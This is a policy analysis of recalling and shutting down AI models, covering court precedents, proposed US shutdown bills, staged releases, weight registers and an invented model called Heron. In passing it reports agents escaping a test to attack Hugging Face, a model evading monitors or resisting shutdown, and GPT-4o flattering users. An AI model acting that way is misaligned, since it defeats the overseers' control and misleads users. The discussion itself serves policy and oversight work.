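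The police could search a home for a model only if having it, or something done with it, were a crime. In 2025 the British government proposed such a law for a narrow case, making it a crime to possess an AI tool designed to generate child sexual abuse images. A similar law for a general-purpose model would immediately make criminals of thousands of people who had downloaded it lawfully, unless the law gave them time to delete it.

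### The DVD program and free speech

An American court has already had to decide whether to order the removal of a program that had been widely copied online. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, and others released DeCSS, a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, put it on his website. Eight film studios sued him under the DMCA's ban on offering tools for breaking copy protection. When a judge ordered Corley to remove the program, he linked to other sites that still had it, and in August 2000 the judge barred the links too. Corley argued that an order would be pointless because the program was already on many other sites, but the judge issued it anyway, partly to deter others.

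Corley appealed on free-speech grounds and lost. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court agreed that computer code is speech, since programmers use it to communicate ideas. But code also makes a computer do something, and the court held that the DMCA targeted that function rather than the ideas. The court therefore applied only a moderate test, which required the ban to serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and not to restrict substantially more speech than necessary.

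The order did not remove DeCSS from the internet. Supporters printed the code on T-shirts and rewrote it as poetry, and a Norwegian court acquitted Johansen. The law had more effect on businesses. 321 Studios, an American company that sold DVD-copying software in shops, closed in 2004 after judges banned its products under the same rule. American shops no longer sold such software, though people who knew where to look could still copy a DVD.

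No American court is publicly known to have decided whether model weights are speech. The argument that they are is weaker than it was for DeCSS, a program people could read, because nobody can read billions of weights. Even if a court treated weights as speech, a government could defend a ban by pointing, as the studios did, to what the file makes a computer do. Its case would be strong for a model that gives nerve-agent instructions, if it could show that milder measures had failed. It would be much weaker if officials banned a model for the political opinions in its answers, since courts apply a far stricter test to bans based on a message. A ban on research papers describing the model would also be hard to defend.

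In May 2013 the State Department, citing export rules, told Defense Distributed, a Texas group, to take down blueprints for a 3D-printed pistol. People had reportedly downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days, and the files stayed on other sites. The group sued, and in 2016 a federal appeals court left the restriction in place without deciding the free-speech issue. Export regulations exempt most published information, but since 2020 they have covered ready-to-print gun files, so posting those online can require a licence. The Commerce Department could write a similar rule for dangerous model weights, but it would then probably have to defend the rule in court on the free-speech issue, which the 2016 ruling left open.

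### Can released weights be recalled?

Many people consider enforcement against distributed copies futile. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* says that neither a company nor any government can take back a model's weights once the company has released them. The reporter Tony Peng argues that weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers, while criminals abroad would download the files anyway.

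MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, disagrees, arguing that bans on guns and child abuse images do a great deal of good even though some people still get them. He says criminals would need a site like Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud company like Amazon to run them, and an American ban can reach both. He expects that a banned model would survive only in the parts of the internet where people trade stolen credit cards, and that ordinary companies would avoid it. He accepts that offshore services are a gap, and proposes to close it by cooperating with other countries, especially China. CEPS likewise wants the EU to place legal duties on GitHub and Hugging Face because the files pass through them.

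The two sides mostly agree that some copies would survive a ban and that most ordinary users would lose theirs or stop using them. They disagree about whether such a ban is worthwhile, which depends on the danger. If Heron gives hospitals wrong drug dosages, the harm comes from ordinary use, so ending most of that use would prevent most of the harm. But if the danger is that one skilled person makes a nerve agent, a ban fails if it misses that person. In MacCarthy's own example, which is of the second kind, a researcher asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer.

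MacCarthy also overstates how much criminals depend on large companies. LLaMA spread by BitTorrent, and small models can run on a laptop. His argument is stronger for the largest models, which need expensive servers to run at a useful speed. Few criminals own such machines, so most would have to rent them.

The cases so far are a poor test of his proposal. Runway removed one copy of Stable Diffusion voluntarily, Meta relied on a doubtful copyright claim, and the privacy regulators never targeted DeepSeek's weights. No order has yet required every major host and cloud provider in several countries to block the same model and keep blocking it. The closest is the DVD case, where the ban kept the program out of shops but enthusiasts could still get it.

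### How much an order could reach

An invented example shows how much the two sides' measures of success can differ. Suppose that people have downloaded Heron 100,000 times, that each download is one copy in use, and that a government orders everyone to stop using it. Hosting services like Fennel hold only 5,000 copies, but each service has many customers, and together they handle 60% of all questions put to Heron. Companies that run Heron for their own staff hold another 25,000 copies, and private users hold 70,000.

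Suppose 95% of hosting services, 80% of companies and 10% of private users obey. Suppose also that another 100 people want to use Heron to break into computer systems and have the skill to do it. Of these, 30 use a hosting service, 10 work at companies that run Heron, and 60 have their own copies and will not obey.

| | Hosting services | Companies | Private users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 5,000 | 25,000 | 70,000 | 100,000 |
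| Share of all use | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Share that obey | 95% | 80% | 10% | |
| Copies taken out of use | 4,750 | 20,000 | 7,000 | 31,750 |
| Share of all use stopped | 57% | 24% | 1% | 82% |
| Capable misusers | 30 | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| Misusers who lose access | 28.5 | 8 | 0 | 36.5 |

The order removes fewer than a third of the copies but stops 82% of the use, because the hosting services obey it. It initially cuts off 36.5 of the 100 misusers, but those people are skilled and motivated, and the model is still available on BitTorrent. If half of them find a copy there, the order will have stopped only about 18 misusers. A government could then truthfully report that it had ended four-fifths of Heron's use, even though more than four-fifths of the misusers were still using the model.

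These rates are guesses, and two of them matter a lot. The first is how many services obey. If half of the use stopped at hosting services moves to services abroad, as Ball feared, the share of use stopped falls from 82% to 53.5%. The second is where the misusers are. If Heron is so large that hardly anyone can run it at home, perhaps 70 of the misusers depend on hosting services, 20 on a company's machines and 10 on their own. The order then cuts off 82.5 of them at first. Finding the files no longer helps them much, because they also need servers to run them on. If only a quarter of them find both, the order still stops about 62.

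Stopping 62 of 100 people who would break into computer systems would prevent a lot of damage. Stopping 62 of 100 people who wanted to make a nerve agent would be much less reassuring, because the other 38 would still have Heron.

The timing of the order also matters. If the government announced the ban ten days before it took effect, misusers who relied on a hosting service could download a copy first. If Alder got the files taken down after only 1,000 downloads, there would be a hundredth as many copies to find, and fewer people would have a reason to keep sharing them.

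## Proposed shutdown powers and release designs that allow withdrawal

Withdrawing a model is much easier if someone has prepared for it before release. Congress could give an authority the power to stop a model and require companies to build the means to do it. Developers could release models gradually, keep an older version ready and record who receives the weights. Members of Congress proposed several shutdown laws in the second half of 2026, after the June order that took two Anthropic models offline and the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. None had passed by early December.

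### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to stop those models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July.

The Act covers a company that offers a model to others through an API, a hosted service or a "similar mechanism", if the model cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and brought in at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. The fictional developer Alder, which spent $300 million training Heron and earns $80 million a month from it, would almost certainly qualify. Companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update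 the definitions every year.

Alder would have to be able to stop Heron from answering, cut off all its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut Heron down completely. When writing the detailed rules, the department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing Heron down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving services that depend on it to an earlier version.

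The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The term includes unintended behaviour by a model that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage. It also includes, even if no one is harmed, a model interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

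*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text requires more than that danger. Suppose an employee reveals that Alder's executives hid a test in which Heron gave usable instructions for a nerve agent. The Secretary could not act on that evidence until someone had used the instructions to kill ten people, unless Heron had also misbehaved in one of the other ways the bill covers. The clause on hidden abilities would not apply to the executives' deception, because it covers only models that deceive their monitors.

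The Act also excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Act would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and ran on models that customers could not use. The government could answer that the Act defines red-teaming, the deliberate search for a model's flaws, as happening in a "controlled environment", and that another company's servers don't fit that description. It would have more trouble answering the point about customers, because the Act applies only if the company offers the model to others.

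An order would suspend Heron and keep the evidence intact, because Alder would have to preserve the model's weights and usage records. Alder would also have to notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check, for example by inspecting Alder's servers. Alder would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but Heron would stay offline in the meantime. If the Secretary did not reply within five days, that would count as a refusal. Alder would have 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

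Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, and other violations $2 million a day. Heron earns about $2.7 million a day, so Alder would lose far more by keeping it online than by switching it off. The EU AI Act's single capped fine might not have that effect.

An order would do little about weights that other people hold. The Act would directly cover a cloud company that sold access to Heron if the company earned enough from the model, but it would not cover a small start-up or the volunteers who downloaded Heron. It probably does not cover a developer that only publishes weights, since a download is not much like a hosted service. The department would have to consider how companies make weights available when it updates the definitions, so it could try to close this gap later.

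### Three bills for the Commerce Department

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared three broader proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* on 4 December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the bill covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as California's SB 53. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property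 damage.

The July version also gives developers more protection than the Kill Switch Act does. The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) explained that a developer could demand a fast hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Each violation could cost up to $10 million per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

Trahan published an outline of a revised version on 19 November. The original barred states from adding their own duties on subjects such as audits and incident reporting, but the revision would let stronger state laws stand. It would also add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, so the emergency power may still change.

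Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further by requiring developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing. This licence most resembles the California permits that Cruise lost. The government could respond to a false safety report by refusing approval. The bill's wording would determine whether it could also revoke approval after discovering a lie.

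Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, though the administration's system is officially voluntary. The president's June executive order on AI security expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy,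 Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would not apply for 18 months. If Congress passed the draft in March 2027, they would take effect in September 2028. Hashim considers this delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
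|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a model | Homeland Security Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary |
| When | After an incident | When a catastrophe is imminent | Before release, by refusing approval | Before release, or in an emergency |
| Who tests models | Nobody | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
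| Status in early December | Introduced in the House | Introduced in the House, under revision | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft |

If Alder lied about testing Heron on drug dosages, the lie alone would probably not justify an emergency order under any of these bills, because the emergency powers depend on danger. The three Commerce bills would make such lies easier to catch, because outsiders would test the model. They could also keep dangerous weights from being published, which the Kill Switch Act could not do.

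Anthropic has drafted a narrower bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above FRONTIER's thresholds. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Chemical weapons are not on that list, so Heron's nerve-agent instructions might not count. Neely's *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to block the release. Neely welcomed a test that courts can enforce, but warned that companies writing their own rules tend to write ones they can meet.

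Senators were negotiating another bill that would let the federal government block releases, but they had not published its text when Stan (2026) described it in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Any bill that does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced in the new Congress. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, Lau and colleagues report. President Trump has resisted measures that could slow the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, notes that overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even with every Democrat in favor, an override would need 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin sees some signs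 that kill switches could win that much support, but thinks stricter rules would have a hard time doing so.

### How OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update

A developer that hosts its model does not need a law to withdraw it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. Over the weekend, users posted examples of the model praising absurd business ideas and applauding someone who said they had stopped taking their medication.

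Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the model's flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It could do this because it had kept that version.

OpenAI published an explanation in early May. The new version had done well in OpenAI's tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and trusted the trial. It had also begun to use people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which it thought had made the model more likely to flatter users. People often like being flattered, so a trial that measured whether they liked the model was unlikely to expose the fault.

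The rollback could not undo advice that people had already followed. It also removed only the update, and the version OpenAI restored was descended from the GPT-4o model whose testing Florida now challenges.

### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few people and watches for problems before giving it to more. Suppose Alder first offers Heron to 1% of its 20 million users, who have a million conversations in the first week. If Heron gives a dangerous dosage answer once in every 50,000 conversations, Alder can expect about 20 cases that week, compared with about 2,000 in a full release. Twenty cases should be enough to notice if someone is checking dosage answers.

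The method is bad at detecting rare misuse. If one user in ten million wants to make a nerve agent, there is only about a 2% chance that the first 200,000 users include one. Alder would learn almost nothing about this danger from the trial and would have to test for it directly.

Releasing in stages is especially useful for open-weight models because Alder can still change its mind until it publishes the files. It could host Heron for six months, license the weights to 30 known organisations for another six, and only then consider posting them online. If it found a fault during the second stage, it would have to contact 30 recipients, whereas after publication it might have to look for 100,000 copies.

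OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use it to produce fake news. The smallest version came out in February and the full one in November, but two Brown University graduates published a replica of the full model in August. A staged release gives a developer time to find problems, but competitors can use that time to catch up.

### Keeping an older version ready

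Storing an old model costs very little, but keeping it ready to serve millions of people costs more. Alder would need enough computing power and regular tests that the switch still worked. It would also have to know that the old version was safer. If Heron 1 and Heron 2 could both explain how to make a nerve agent, going back would not help.

The companies that built products on Heron also need to prepare. The hospital supplier Marsh Health may have written its prompts for Heron 2, so its dosage tool could make mistakes with Heron 1. Marsh Health could test both versions on the same 500 dosage questions every month and tell hospitals in advance which functions it would turn off if only Heron 1 were available.

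### Registers and deletion clauses

Alder could keep a register of everyone it sends Heron's weights to, listing each recipient's name and address, the machines that hold the model, and anyone the recipient may pass it to. If each copy contained a different secret reply, Alder could match a leaked file to its entry in the register. If the EU asked Alder to recall Heron, Alder would already know whom to contact, whereas Rite Aid had to track down its recipients after the FTC's order.

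A register does not prevent leaks. When Meta's LLaMA leaked, secret replies might have shown whose copy had leaked, but Meta still could not have recovered the files.

The register would be most useful alongside a contract clause that requires deletion on notice. Many licences require deletion only if the recipient breaks their terms. Meta's Llama 2 licence, for instance, told users to delete the model if Meta ended the licence over a breach. A user who had done nothing wrong could keep the model even if Meta had discovered a serious fault. The licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5 asked users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version but did not require them to delete the old one.

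A better clause would also apply when a safety claim about the model proves false. It could give Marsh Health five days to stop using Heron and ten to delete it, along with any fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions. Marsh Health would send Alder a signed certificate listing the deleted files, and would have to include the same clause in any contract passing the model on. The clause should also specify whether it covers distilled models.

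Marsh Health would be right to worry that Alder might use such a clause to force it onto a more expensive product. The contract could require deletion only after a regulator's order or a finding by an agreed outside laboratory, and make Alder refund the licence fee.

Alder could also encrypt the weights so that they run only on protected processors that obtain a new key from Alder every week. If Alder stopped issuing keys, the model would stop working. But Marsh Health's tool would also fail if Alder went bankrupt or its key server broke down. A recipient who extracted the unencrypted weights could keep them forever.

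### Deposits and insurance

American law requires surface coal mining companies to post a bond before they dig, and regulators can spend it on restoring the land if a company does not. A similar arrangement could work for model weights. The laboratory Brightwater would pay a deposit to an independent holder and get it back after Alder had confirmed the deletion as far as it could. Brightwater would lose the deposit if a copy with its secret reply appeared online.

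Like a fine, the deposit must be larger when cheating is less likely to be caught. If Brightwater could sell a copy for $2 million and Alder had a 50% chance of tracing it, the deposit would have to exceed $4 million. Few university laboratories could afford that. They could buy insurance instead, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect their security before covering them.

Developers could also insure against the cost of refunds and replacement products after a recall. Marsh Health would then be more likely to be paid if Alder ran out of money. But insurers generally refuse to pay for a customer's deliberate wrongdoing, so a policy might not cover Alder if its executives had lied. A fund that Alder paid into before release would be more reliable, because the money would be available whether or not they had lied.

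### Objections to a standing shutdown power

A government could use a shutdown power against a company it dislikes. The Kill Switch Act leaves considerable room for this. Its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes a model behaving contrary to an instruction in a "high-stakes context", which models sometimes do without hurting anyone. An emergency order can also suspend an individual account that the Secretary considers a risk, so an official could in principle have a journalist's account suspended. The order has to be proportionate, but the Secretary who issued it would be the first to review it.

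Even without such a law, the Commerce Secretary used export rules against Anthropic in June. A law helps only if it replaces these improvised powers with better-defined ones. The July version of FRONTIER tries to do this by making its procedure the only way federal officials can restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, though an official could still claim a different reason, such as espionage. The Kill Switch Act does not make its procedure exclusive, so it would add a new power and leave the old ones in place.

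Court review also has to be fast, since the Commerce Secretary lifted the June order before any judge could rule on it. Congress could make emergency orders expire after a set time, such as ten days, unless a judge extended them. The government would have to present its evidence while the company could still benefit from winning.

Withdrawing a model harms the people who depend on it, even when the order is justified. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised this concern for businesses, but individual users are affected too. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained about losing a model they had grown attached to that the company quickly restored it for paying customers. The Kill Switch Act's milder steps would reduce this harm. For instance, the Secretary could order Alder to block chemistry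 questions while leaving the hospitals' dosage tools running. Blocking one subject would not be enough, though, if Heron itself were trying to evade its monitors.

Researchers also object that a deletion clause could make published experiments impossible to repeat. They use open weights to examine how models work, including how safeguards fail, and other scientists need the same files to check the results. The Kill Switch Act's exemptions protect most academic work, and a developer could let a public laboratory keep a sealed copy for approved studies. A sealed copy would work well for a university with a formal project but badly for an independent researcher who found a flaw by experimenting at home. Open access may be worth the risk for a model that gives wrong dosages, but probably not for one that gives nerve-agent instructions.

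Finally, opponents fear that shutdown powers would help foreign developers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, but he still wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The harm to American companies depends on how often the government uses the power. A 20-day suspension of Heron once in three years would take it offline for less than 2% of that period. A long review before every release would slow American developers much more, so the objection is stronger against MONITOR's licences than against an emergency power.

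A shutdown could also push customers towards models that nobody can switch off. If Heron went offline, some companies would move to a Chinese open-weight model on their own servers and might not come back. The Kill Switch Act does not exempt foreign companies, so it could apply to a Chinese company that earned enough from hosting its model. It would not reach the downloaded copies. Alder could keep more of those customers by having a tested older version ready on the day of a shutdown order.
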